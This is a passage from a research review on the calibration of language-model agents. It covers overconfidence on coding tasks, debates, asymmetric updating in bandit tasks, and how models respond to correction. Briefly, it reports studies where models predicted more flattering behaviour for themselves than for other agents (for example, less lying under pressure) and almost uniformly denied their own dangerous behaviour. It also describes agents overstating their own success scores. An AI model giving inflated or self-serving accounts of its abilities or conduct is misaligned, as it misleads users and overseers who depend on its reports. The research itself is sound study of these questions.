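In the third experiment, ten models attempted 499 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they eventually solved than on tasks they failed, so their discrimination improved at first, but it later deteriorated. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

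This is the reverse of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also differed in who made the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment the working agent judged its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the transcript under a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. If models trust an answer more when it appears as their own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, we would expect a difference in this direction. Nobody seems to have compared the two setups on the same model and tasks, which would be an easy way to test this explanation.

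### Debates in which only one side can win

A debate avoids the problem of task difficulty. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 three-round debates between ten models on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. One side wins each debate, so calibrated bets must average 50% across the two sides, however hard the motion is and whoever wins. In the June 2025 figures, the average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a bet of at least 75%.

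Two debaters with different information can both be confident of winning without contradiction, and here each bet before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. Their shared confidence is therefore not strictly the logical impossibility that Prasad and Nguyen call it. The debaters' average confidence is stronger evidence, because it rules out hard questions, ignorance and evenly balanced overprecision as explanations. It also doesn't depend on deciding who won, which matters because the AI judges disagreed with one another and even with their own earlier verdicts.

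The experiment doesn't rule out optimism on the debater's own behalf, overestimation of oneself or affirmation bias. It also introduces another possible explanation, since the prompts had the model argue for one side for three rounds, and one-sided arguments may persuade the model that writes them. A variant of the experiment supports this last explanation. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt gave their chance of winning as exactly 50%, the opening bets averaged 50.0%, but the closing bets averaged 57.1%. The opening average isn't very informative, because models tend to repeat a probability that the prompt supplies. The rise is harder to justify, because the two copies can't both have become more likely to win. Asking models to think through why their opponent might win cut the usual rise of 10 or 11 points to about 3.

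### Measurements on models of late 2026

More recent models err in different directions. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) reports preliminary tests in which agents rebuilt a program from scratch and then estimated their own score from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, and sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

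Opus 5's underestimates are not enough to show that it is pessimistic. Its average score was 96.8%, so on average it could have overestimated by only about 3 points, but it could have underestimated by far more. On one program where the two models scored only 7% and 14.5%, both guessed about 70%. An agent with only a rough idea of how its work went would underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones, which is the hard-easy effect again.

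That explanation doesn't fit the results in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026). Three open models predicted their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting, on an easier and a harder benchmark. GLM-5.2, the largest, was 13 percentage points too high on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. Tmax-9B was 22 and 24 points too high, and Qwen3.5-9B was 38 and 41. GLM-5.2 solved about 73% of the easier tasks, so a vague estimate pulled towards 50% would have been too low. The predictions also fell almost as much as true success did from the easier benchmark to the harder one, so they reflected the extra difficulty but were too high on both. Individual predictions could still be very poor. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of its 32.

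The main experiment in *AgentTime* is evidence against the idea that a model rates everything about its own performance too favourably. It asked agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. People usually underestimate how long tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated both its scores and the time it needed, and only the first error makes it look better than it is. The time forecasts are otherwise weak evidence about optimism. They may partly reflect how long people take, since most text about programming describes human work.

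### Follow-up questions that would separate the explanations

Four additions to "Will you succeed?" would help. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only error present.

| Explanation | Chance of not succeeding | Another agent's chance | Chance of completing a task the user hopes will fail | Range for the number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Too low | Too high | Too low | Centred too high |
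| Overestimating itself | Too low | About right | Too high | Centred too high |
| Affirmation bias | Too high | Too high | Too high | About right |
| Overprecision | Too close to 0 or 1 | Too close to 0 or 1 | Too close to 0 or 1 | Too narrow |

The model's estimate of its chance of not succeeding is the easiest to collect. The evaluator should ask for it in a separate request, so that the model doesn't just subtract its first answer from 100, and should word the two questions as exact complements. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a test of how wording changes models' advice, pairs an "80% chance of success" with a "20% chance of not succeeding", and the same pairing would work here. Suppose an agent that succeeds 35% of the time gives 73% to success and 50% to not succeeding. The second answer implies a 50% chance of success, so the midpoint of the two estimates is 61.5%. Affirmation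 bias accounts for 11.5 points of the original 38-point error, and the other 26.5 need a different explanation. None of the studies of agents' success described here collected this second estimate.

Questions about another agent also require measuring that agent's real success rate, because otherwise a fair judgement that it is worse will look like conceit. The closest existing test is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026), whose twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Models predicted how often "you" would behave in a certain way, and separately how often "capable AI agents in general" would. The predictions for "you" were 15 points lower on six tests of harmful behaviour, such as lying under pressure, and higher on a test of ability. Affirmation bias can't explain this pattern, because it would raise the predictions for both subjects on every test.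 Asking a model about itself seems to make its answer more flattering. However, Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, and most of the behaviours concern what a model would choose to do rather than what it can do.

Testing a model on tasks that the user hopes it will fail would separate optimism from overestimation of its own skill. For example, a company might ask an agent to break into the company's login system, hoping that the attempt fails. An agent that is optimistic on the company's behalf would underestimate its chance of getting in, while one that overrates its own skill would overestimate it. However, a model may treat finishing any assigned job as the good outcome, so the prompt has to make clear what the user hopes for. Safety training may also lead a model to deny that it could do harm, and a low estimate for that reason wouldn't be evidence of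 optimism. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, questions about a model's own dangerous behaviour produced almost constant denial on one test.

A range is the only one of the four that measures overprecision directly. The evaluator gives the agent a batch of tasks, for example 20, and asks for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the number it will complete. If the agent answers 12 to 16 and completes 7, its estimate was too high and its range missed. An agent that answers 4 to 18 may have the same central estimate but represents its uncertainty much more accurately. One batch gives only one hit or miss, so the test needs many batches, ideally with different kinds of task. With 50 independent batches, a well-calibrated agent's ranges would contain the result 45 times, give or take 4.

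## Unequal learning from good and bad news

Suppose the coding agent gives a patch a 60% chance of working and then runs a test. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a failure has one of 1/4, so Bayes' rule requires 86% after a pass and 27% after a failure. The agent raises its forecast to 85% after a pass but lowers it only to 57% after a failure, so its update ratios are 0.96 and 0.09. An evaluator who looked only at failures would call the agent rigid, while one who looked only at passes would find almost nothing wrong. The two ratios average about 0.5, which looks like general under-updating. Because the agent's forecasts rise readily after passes but barely fall after failures, they will end up too high, which looks like optimism.

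Psychologists have argued for years about whether people learn unequally from good and bad news. In the process, they found artefacts that could also affect the same test on a language model.

### The belief-update task

In the usual version of the task, a person estimates her chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as cancer or car theft. She then sees how common the event is among people like her, and estimates her own chance again. A figure lower than she expected is good news and a higher one is bad news. Her update is how far her estimate moves in the direction of the news.

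Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, tested 27 people. They secretly manipulated the base rates so that good and bad surprises were almost equally large, at 13.5 and 13.9 percentage points. Participants moved their risk estimates by 7.5 points on average after good news and 6.5 after bad news. Participants had also guessed each base rate beforehand. Given those guesses and how they rated their own risk against the average, Bayes' rule would have moved them 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad. They therefore showed some rigidity in both directions and a modest optimism bias, moving about 68% as far as Bayes' rule implied after good news and 54% after bad news.

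### The dispute over the human results

In 2016 Shah, Harris and colleagues argued that the optimistic pattern is a statistical artefact. Garrett and Sharot (2017) restate that argument and reply to it in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*.

One objection is that comparing news with a person's estimate of her own risk can misclassify it. Somebody might put her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, and then learn that the average is 30%. This looks like bad news compared with her own 10%, but she has learned that robbery is rarer than she thought. Garrett and Sharot answer that two earlier studies sorted the news by people's guesses about the average and still found the asymmetry. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux sorted it that way too.

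Another objection is that perfectly rational people can appear optimistic. Suppose a woman's odds of getting a disease are half the average and the true base rate is 30%, which makes her own risk 17.6%. If she had thought the base rate was 40%, learning the true rate should lower her estimate of her own risk from 25% by 7.4 points. If she had thought it was 20%, her estimate should rise from 11.1% by 6.5 points. She was wrong about the base rate by 10 points in both cases and updates correctly each time, yet her estimate changes more after good news. For somebody whose odds are double the average, the correct updates are 11.0 points after good news and 12.8 after bad, so the same rational behaviour looks pessimistic.

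Shah and colleagues' simulation showed an optimistic pattern in rational agents, but 93% of those agents had below-average odds. Garrett and Sharot replied that their own 32 participants put their odds at a mean of 1.12 times the average, which would produce little asymmetry. This reply is fairly weak because averaging ratios is misleading. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite, but their mean is 1.25. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data, the mean was about 1.55 even though 56% of the ratios were below 1. The event-by-event Bayesian calculation is much more convincing, and it gave slightly larger rational updates after bad news.

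Shah and colleagues also found that people changed their estimates more after bad news when the events were pleasant. People therefore moved further whenever the figure was lower than they expected, whether that was good or bad news. Garrett and Sharot attribute this pattern to the choice of events, most of which had low base rates. If the base rate is 30% and first estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, estimates above the base rate are 35 points away on average and estimates below it are 15 points away. Somebody who always moves halfway will therefore move an average of 17.5 points down or 7.5 points up. In simulations with Shah and colleagues' base rates, unbiased agents reproduced the pattern every time. With balanced base rates, Garrett and Sharot found optimistic updating in people for both pleasant and unpleasant everyday events. But their simulation also supports the critics,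 because it shows that a list of rare misfortunes can make unbiased people look optimistic.

Neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent, are an obvious control because news about them is neither good nor bad. Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn (2022) reported that people still updated more when an event was less likely than expected. Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. They object that Burton and colleagues' base rates averaged about 30% on a 0 to 100 scale, which creates the artefact just described, and that the main analysis did not account for how much the effect varied between people. When they pooled all 500 participants, three of the four supplementary analyses fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06 or 0.07) and the fourth was clearly significant. These results are weaker than Burton and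 colleagues claimed, but they are not good evidence that the effect is absent.

The new experiment, with 100 people and balanced base rates, is better evidence. Its main analysis showed no difference between upward and downward updates (*p* = 0.74), and two others showed larger upward updates. Garrett and Sharot count another analysis as agreeing with Burton and colleagues, although by their printed formula, people again fell further short of Bayes' rule when updating downwards. Garrett and Sharot did not preregister the study, and some disagreement among this many analyses is unsurprising.

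Defenders of the optimism account have to show that the asymmetry depends on valence. Relative to each person's own Bayesian update, people should lower their estimates more than they raise them for unpleasant events, raise them more than they lower them for pleasant events, and do both equally for neutral events. Critics have to show either that unbiased agents would produce the same results given participants' actual estimates, or that the asymmetry appears for neutral events in a balanced design. The defenders currently have the stronger case, but the effect looks small, and Garrett and Sharot are long-standing defenders of the optimism account.

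Other biases can also look like optimism. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) had people estimate the share of red balls in an urn from a series of draws. He fitted a model with separate terms for good news, bad news, confirmation of earlier beliefs and reactions to streaks. Biases towards or against a preferred outcome looked less common once the model included the other biases, especially overreaction to streaks.

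Even a real asymmetry could result from optimism rather than cause it. Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, simulated agents with a general belief that their surroundings tend to produce good outcomes. Because of that belief, the agents treated good observations as more informative and so learned more from them.

### Separate learning rates for wins and losses

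Most experiments on language models use a simpler task, in which the learner chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what the chosen one pays. Researchers then fit the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard description of learning from 1972. It gives each machine a value *V*, the payout the learner expects from it, and moves that value some of the way towards each payout *r*. The version that matters here has one learning rate for results better than expected and another for results worse than expected:

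$$V_{\text{new}}=V+\begin{cases}\alpha^{+}(r-V) & \text{if } r>V\\ \alpha^{-}(r-V) & \text{if } r<V\end{cases}$$

A second part of the model turns values into choices. The learner tends to pick the machine with the higher value, and a parameter called the inverse temperature sets how reliably it does so.

Suppose a win pays $0.50, a loss pays nothing, and the learner starts by valuing a machine at $0.25. The table shows one win and then one loss. Researchers estimated the unequal rates for an early Claude model, and the equal rate is the average of the two.

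| Learning rates | Start | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 for wins, 0.10 for losses | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.485 for both | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With unequal rates, the win adds 0.87 × 0.25, or 0.22, and the loss removes only a tenth of the new value. After one win and one loss, the machine's estimated value is much higher than it was at the start. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux fitted a similar model to their participants' data and found rates of 0.81 for good news and 0.69 for bad.

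The error doesn't wash out with experience. If a machine pays *R* with probability *p*, the learner's average value over many plays settles where the expected rises and falls cancel:

$$\bar V=R\,\frac{p\,\alpha^{+}}{p\,\alpha^{+}+(1-p)\,\alpha^{-}}$$

With equal rates this is *pR*, the true average payout. With rates of 0.87 and 0.10, the learner's average estimate for a machine that wins a quarter of the time is $0.37 per play, although the machine pays an average of $0.125. The learner behaves as if the machine won 74% of the time. So unequal learning can produce a large and permanent optimism bias, sustained by the learner's weak response to each loss.

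### Three experiments on an early Claude model

The rates in the table come from Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They tested Claude v1.3, which is several generations old, on tasks that psychologists had used with people. In the first task, the model made 96 visits to four casinos with two machines each, and each prompt listed the results so far. Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rate averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse ones. People had shown a weaker form of the same asymmetry in this task.

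In another experiment, the language model also saw what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid. It again learned more from good results on the chosen machine, but it learned more from bad results on the unchosen one. A simpler learning model fitted the data even better, with one rate for results that supported the choice (a win on the chosen machine or a loss on the other) and a lower rate for results that counted against it.

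The last experiment mixed the model's own plays with plays by "someone else". Its learning rates for its own plays were 0.35 after good results and 0.08 after bad ones, but a single rate was enough to describe how it learned from the other player. This is the weakest of the findings because it depends on comparing fitted models with one and two rates for the other player's results, and the comparison penalises the extra rate. The comparison favoured the one-rate model with an average probability of 0.77, so a small asymmetry may have gone undetected.

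Schubert and colleagues call the asymmetry for chosen machines an optimism bias, but confirmation bias, which they also mention, fits the whole pattern better. A learner that was optimistic about slot machines would give too much weight to wins on either of them. Claude v1.3 gave less weight to wins than to losses on the machine it had passed over, which favours the conclusion that it had chosen correctly. The results for the other player also fit confirmation bias. Another player's win is good news, since the model can play that machine next, but it doesn't confirm any choice the model has made.

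Optimism can still explain the results if the good outcome is defined as having chosen well, so that a win on the machine the model didn't choose counts as bad news. Under that definition, this task cannot distinguish optimism from confirmation bias, because the model always picks the machine it expects to pay. A task could distinguish them by asking a model to predict which of a user's two patches will fail. Confirmation bias would make the model learn more when the patch it named failed, and optimism would make it learn more when that patch worked.

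Perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever happened, could also explain the result. A model that does this will seem to ignore both losses on the chosen machine and wins on the other. The fit will then give two low learning rates, even if the model's beliefs about the machines are sound. Gumaan's small models, which copied failed tool calls from the transcript, show one way perseveration can arise. Copying a machine's name is less likely when the prompt reports both machines after every visit, but the model could still copy whichever one "you played". Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain the learning rates. Adding a repetition term to the fitted model would be a fairly simple check.

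### Whether unequal learning is a mistake

Schubert and colleagues argue that the asymmetry may be rational. They trained small networks from scratch on many two-machine problems with random win probabilities, rewarding them only for their winnings. Such training tends to produce learners close to the Bayesian ideal. The trained networks did better than Claude v1.3 and people, and their fitted learning rates showed the same three patterns.

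Such learning might help a learner stay with a good machine after a loss. Suppose a machine wins three times and then loses once. A learner that uses the same rate, 0.485, for wins and losses now values the machine at $0.24. That is below the $0.25 it gives an untried machine, so it will tend to leave. Leaving is a poor decision, because a Bayesian who began with no idea of the odds would give the machine a 67% chance of winning next time. The unequal learner still values the machine at $0.45 and stays. A learner with a low rate for both wins and losses would also avoid the mistake, but it would take longer to recognise a good machine.

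This argument applies to the choices but not to the forecasts. A slot-machine task rewards picking the better machine, so inflated values do no harm if they still rank the machines correctly. But a model with those values would badly mislead a user if it reported a 74% chance of winning on a machine that wins 25% of the time.

The results from the trained networks also make it less clear what the fitted rates measure. If a nearly ideal learner looks asymmetric when researchers fit this learning model to its choices, the same result for Claude doesn't establish that Claude's beliefs were biased. Researchers could address this directly by asking Claude for each machine's chance of paying as well as for its choice. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models still learn unequally when doing so reduces their reward.

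### Evidence from other and newer models

In the closest thing to a replication, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five slot-machine tasks that reported the results of all the available machines. The average learning rate was 0.48 for results that confirmed the model's choice and 0.17 for results that didn't. Adding explicit comparisons between the machines to the prompt barely changed these rates (0.51 and 0.18). So the pattern wasn't peculiar to Claude, but the fitted learning models again had no term for repeating a choice, and the experiment had no condition in which someone else played.

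No published study seems to have repeated all three of Schubert and colleagues' experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. A different kind of test gives some support for the role of choice. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, and reported that the resulting shift in the model's stated attitudes depended on whether the prompt let it "freely choose" a side.

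In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets 100 times, answering with a single letter each time. When both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time and the randomness settings were at their lowest, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to slow learning combined with very consistent choice. The learning model they fitted used the same learning rate for wins and losses, so it couldn't have detected unequal learning.

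The fitted model also seems incomplete. If rewards count as 0 and 1, a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has an average learned value of 0.25. Wang and colleagues capped the inverse temperature at 5, and nearly all their estimates were at the cap. Even at that cap, a learner that values one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 would pick the worse one about 22% of the time, far more often than DeepSeek or Gemini-2.5 switched. Unequal learning could explain the gap by inflating the value of the favoured planet, but so could a simple tendency to repeat choices. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a perseveration term. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's play in a repeated game with a program that has both separate learning rates for wins and losses and a perseverance term. Fitting a model of this kind could help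 distinguish the two explanations.

Existing data might also help. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with job offers, GPT-4.1's average estimate of its own success hardly changed over nine offers. That average combines sequences with different successes and failures, so it could stay flat either because the model ignored all feedback or because rises after successes cancelled out falls after failures. Comparing the estimates that follow a success with those that follow a failure would show whether the model learned more from one than from the other.

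When the news concerns somebody else, a model can respond more to bad news than to good. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In 4,545 cases, they made the patients' breathing measurements better or worse by matched amounts. Strongly worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while strongly better ones lowered it by 26. Part of that gap is mechanical, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, worsening still had the larger effect for moderate and strong evidence, but not for subtle evidence.

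Pessimism would explain this result, and so would affirmation bias, because the question names the ventilator and worse measurements make "yes" more likely. Asking for the chance that the patient *won't* need one would separate the two. Confirmation bias doesn't explain the result, because it would make a model that had given a low risk respond more to improvement, and the tilt towards worsening was largest among the patients with the lowest earlier estimates. The model may also be partly right to respond more to worsening. Zeng and Zhang matched the changes in the measurements, not their likelihood ratios, and a sharp fall in blood oxygen may be stronger evidence that a patient needs a ventilator than an equal rise is that she doesn't.

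## Whether overconfidence explains resistance to correction

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with job offers, GPT-4.1's estimates of its own success were too high, and they hardly changed after it failed. It is natural to suspect that the model ignored its failures because it was so sure of itself. The argument behind that suspicion has two premises:

- A confident belief rests on a lot of evidence.
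- A belief that rests on a lot of evidence moves little when more arrives.

One argument is that an overconfident model's beliefs will change too little because it holds them with high confidence. If overconfidence did cause rigidity in this way, fixing the overconfidence would also fix the rigidity.

The argument that overconfidence explains resistance to correction fails because its two premises are true of different kinds of belief. The first premise, that confidence reflects the amount of evidence, holds for beliefs about a single claim, such as whether the bug is in the login code. The second, that more evidence makes a belief harder to change, holds for beliefs about a rate, such as the share of an agent's patches that work.

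### Confidence in a single claim

Suppose the coding agent starts with even odds that the bug is in the login code and ends up 95% confident. Its evidence must favour the claim by 19 to 1 on balance. A later failed test should still lower its confidence, because a likelihood ratio of 1/4 divides any odds by four. As in the earlier example, the correct update takes an agent from 95% to 83%, or from 70% to 37%.

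An evaluator who measured the change in percentage points would conclude that the confident agent was nearly three times as stubborn. Counting changed answers would be even more misleading. The agent that started at 70% now thinks the bug is somewhere else, while the other needs three independent failures of this kind, which lower its confidence to 83%, 54% and then 23%, before it changes its answer. An observer who saw it still patching the login code after two failed tests would call it rigid, even though it has revised its belief by exactly the right amount each time.

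Overconfidence makes this agent hold on to wrong answers for longer than it should, even though it revises its estimates correctly. Suppose that only 70% of the claims to which it assigns 95% probability are true. After one failed test, its estimate falls to 83% when it should be 37%, so its error grows from 25 points to 46. The fault is in the starting estimate, and recalibrating that estimate would fix it. Training the agent to react more strongly to evidence would make it overreact wherever its starting estimates were sound.

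### Belief content and belief weight

When the unknown is a rate, however, a predicted probability does not show how far new evidence should move it. Suppose an observer at first considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next toss is heads. One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If sixteen more tosses then produce twelve heads, the predictions become 70% and 57%. The prediction based on more tosses moved less, as it should, although both started at 50%.

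A high probability is also a poor guide to how strongly a prediction will resist correction. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, three heads in three tosses give an 80% chance of heads on the next toss, and so do 79 heads in 98. After sixteen more tosses with only four heads, the first prediction falls to 38% and the second to 72%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, a study from November 2026, call the current prediction a belief's content and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both in nine models whose parameters are public, with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model received evidence about a coin in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads, followed by *m* new tosses (usually 16) with a proportion κ of heads. The researchers varied both proportions and fitted a line to the model's predictions:

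$$p_{\text{after}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa\qquad\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here *a* is the influence that the old evidence still has, *S* is the influence of the new tosses, and *w* is the weight. For a Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, so the weight is 64. A model with slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 would be treating the 64 tosses as if there had been only 20.

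The same 64 tosses were presented either as a record listing every outcome or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so each should count as 64 observations. Across the nine models, the record counted as 20 to 53 observations and the summary as 9 to 151. The weight also depended on whether the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one. The table gives the weights for five of the larger models when they answered without reasoning first.

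| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Most of these weights are below 64, which means that the models gave new tosses too much influence. But Qwen3.8-27B was over-responsive when it had read a record and rigid when it had read a summary of the same tosses. Its current prediction couldn't have shown how it would respond to new tosses. Li and colleagues compared records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same prediction, and in five of the six models they tested this way, the predictions still moved by different amounts. In four of the five, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after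 a record, while in Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a record.

They propose that a model stores no count of its evidence, and that the strength of its belief depends on rereading the text in front of it. They used reasoning models to check this. When allowed to reason, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. These models then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or a record. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

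Li and colleagues also changed predictions without supplying any evidence. They took the difference between a model's activations for records with 75% heads and for records with 25%, and added it to the model's activations. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, raising the prediction this way did not make it harder to correct. After sixteen tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for beliefs that came from real records. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the artificial belief lasted at least as well as a real one.

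None of this measures overconfidence directly. The method fits a single weight to predictions based on 25% to 75% heads, so it can't show whether models hold extreme predictions more firmly than moderate ones. It does show that the weight can't be inferred from the prediction. Measuring the weight of GPT-4.1's starting estimates would help settle whether it was rigid about the job offers.

### Whether confident answers are harder to correct

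Jiang and colleagues tested whether confidence was related to their models' continued failure despite good feedback. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's first answer. On five-digit multiplication, confidence was not significantly related to final accuracy or to improvement over the rounds of feedback in either Llama 4 Scout or Llama 4 Maverick. Scout's results on other questions showed no consistent pattern. Improvement was greatest at medium confidence on difficult science questions, tended to be greater at low confidence on two broad tests of knowledge, and varied erratically with confidence on trivia.

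The multiplication result is the most useful of these. Scout got only 2.2% of the problems right at the first attempt, so nearly every confident answer was overconfident and nearly every problem needed correcting. On easier questions, the improvement in accuracy is misleading. If feedback corrected half the errors among both confident and unconfident answers, accuracy could rise from 90% to 95% for the confident ones but from 30% to 65% for the unconfident ones.

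Jiang and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out overconfidence as a cause, but their measure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The models worked through the multiplications step by step, so most of the tokens probably belonged to the working, and a model can be confident about how to set out a multiplication but unsure of the result. They also measured confidence before any feedback, so the measure would miss confidence that built up as the model's own failed answers accumulated in the transcript. Final accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that repeats its wrong answer from one that replaces it with another wrong answer, although only the first has resisted correction.

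Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, used a cleaner measure of confidence, the probability of the letter that a model chose on a multiple-choice question. After each answer, right or wrong, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Confidence predicted fairly well which right answers models would keep, with discrimination scores of 0.72 to 0.80. But when Qwen3-4B had room for a full reply, it still gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, not much less than the 13.6% for all its right answers.

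The length of the reply affected wrong answers much more than right ones. When limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its mistakes on a broad test of knowledge. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%. The questions were the same and the first answers almost identical, so the model's initial confidence can't account for the difference. An evaluator who allowed only short replies would have judged the model stubborn, when it mostly needed space to work the problem again. With the longer limit, the model also abandoned more of its right answers (13.6%, up from 8.4%), but its accuracy was still 5.7 points higher after the challenge than before it. Lee tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and the challenge contained no information, so it is unclear how far these results apply to larger models with real feedback.

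Models can abandon confident mistakes. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study in which two models debated questions about cause and effect, reports that debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence. This count would be more informative alongside the number of equally confident mistakes that survived. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models with lower initial confidence were more easily persuaded. However, it also reports that asking for a confidence score made answers less robust in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, so measuring confidence can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

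### Advice that agrees or disagrees

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models advice of a stated reliability so they could compare each revision with Bayes' rule. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave another model's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma faced 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

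Before giving any advice, the researchers measured Gemma's confidence as the token probability of the option it first chose, adjusted to bring it close to the model's accuracy. In the hidden condition, Gemma had no record of its first answer, so a preference for staying consistent with that answer could not influence its second. Researchers cannot create this condition with human participants.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its original answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was 21 points higher than Bayes' rule implied. When the answer was hidden, its confidence differed from the Bayesian value by only 0.1 points. Seeing the answer added no information about the city, so the 21-point excess is overconfidence, and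 it occurred alongside fewer changes of answer.

Kumaran and colleagues ran three checks on this effect:

- **Copying.** Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, which it could do perfectly, and sometimes saw a wrong answer presented as its own. It changed 74.5% of those, compared with 8.8% of its real answers. It was therefore not just copying, although it still kept a quarter of the wrong answers, perhaps partly because some of the advice supported them.
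- **Knowledge in the prompt.** Gemma might trust a visible answer more than facts it has to recall. But the effect remained when the cities were invented and the prompt listed all their latitudes, with changes in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
- **Authorship.** When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared, with 33.2% changes when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

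The last result fits the extra trust that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in text presented as a model's own.

Gemma also reacted far too strongly to disagreement, which weakens the apparent support so far for the argument that confidence leads to rigidity. With its answer hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice raised it by 1.095 times the required amount. For example, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers.

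Those ratios are in percentage points, so they partly depend on where the beliefs started. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret. On a question with two options, a Bayesian should switch to a dissenting adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the Bayesian's own confidence. The table compares that rule with the confidence at which Gemma, with its answer hidden, was equally likely to switch or stay.

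| Adviser's accuracy | Bayesian's switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

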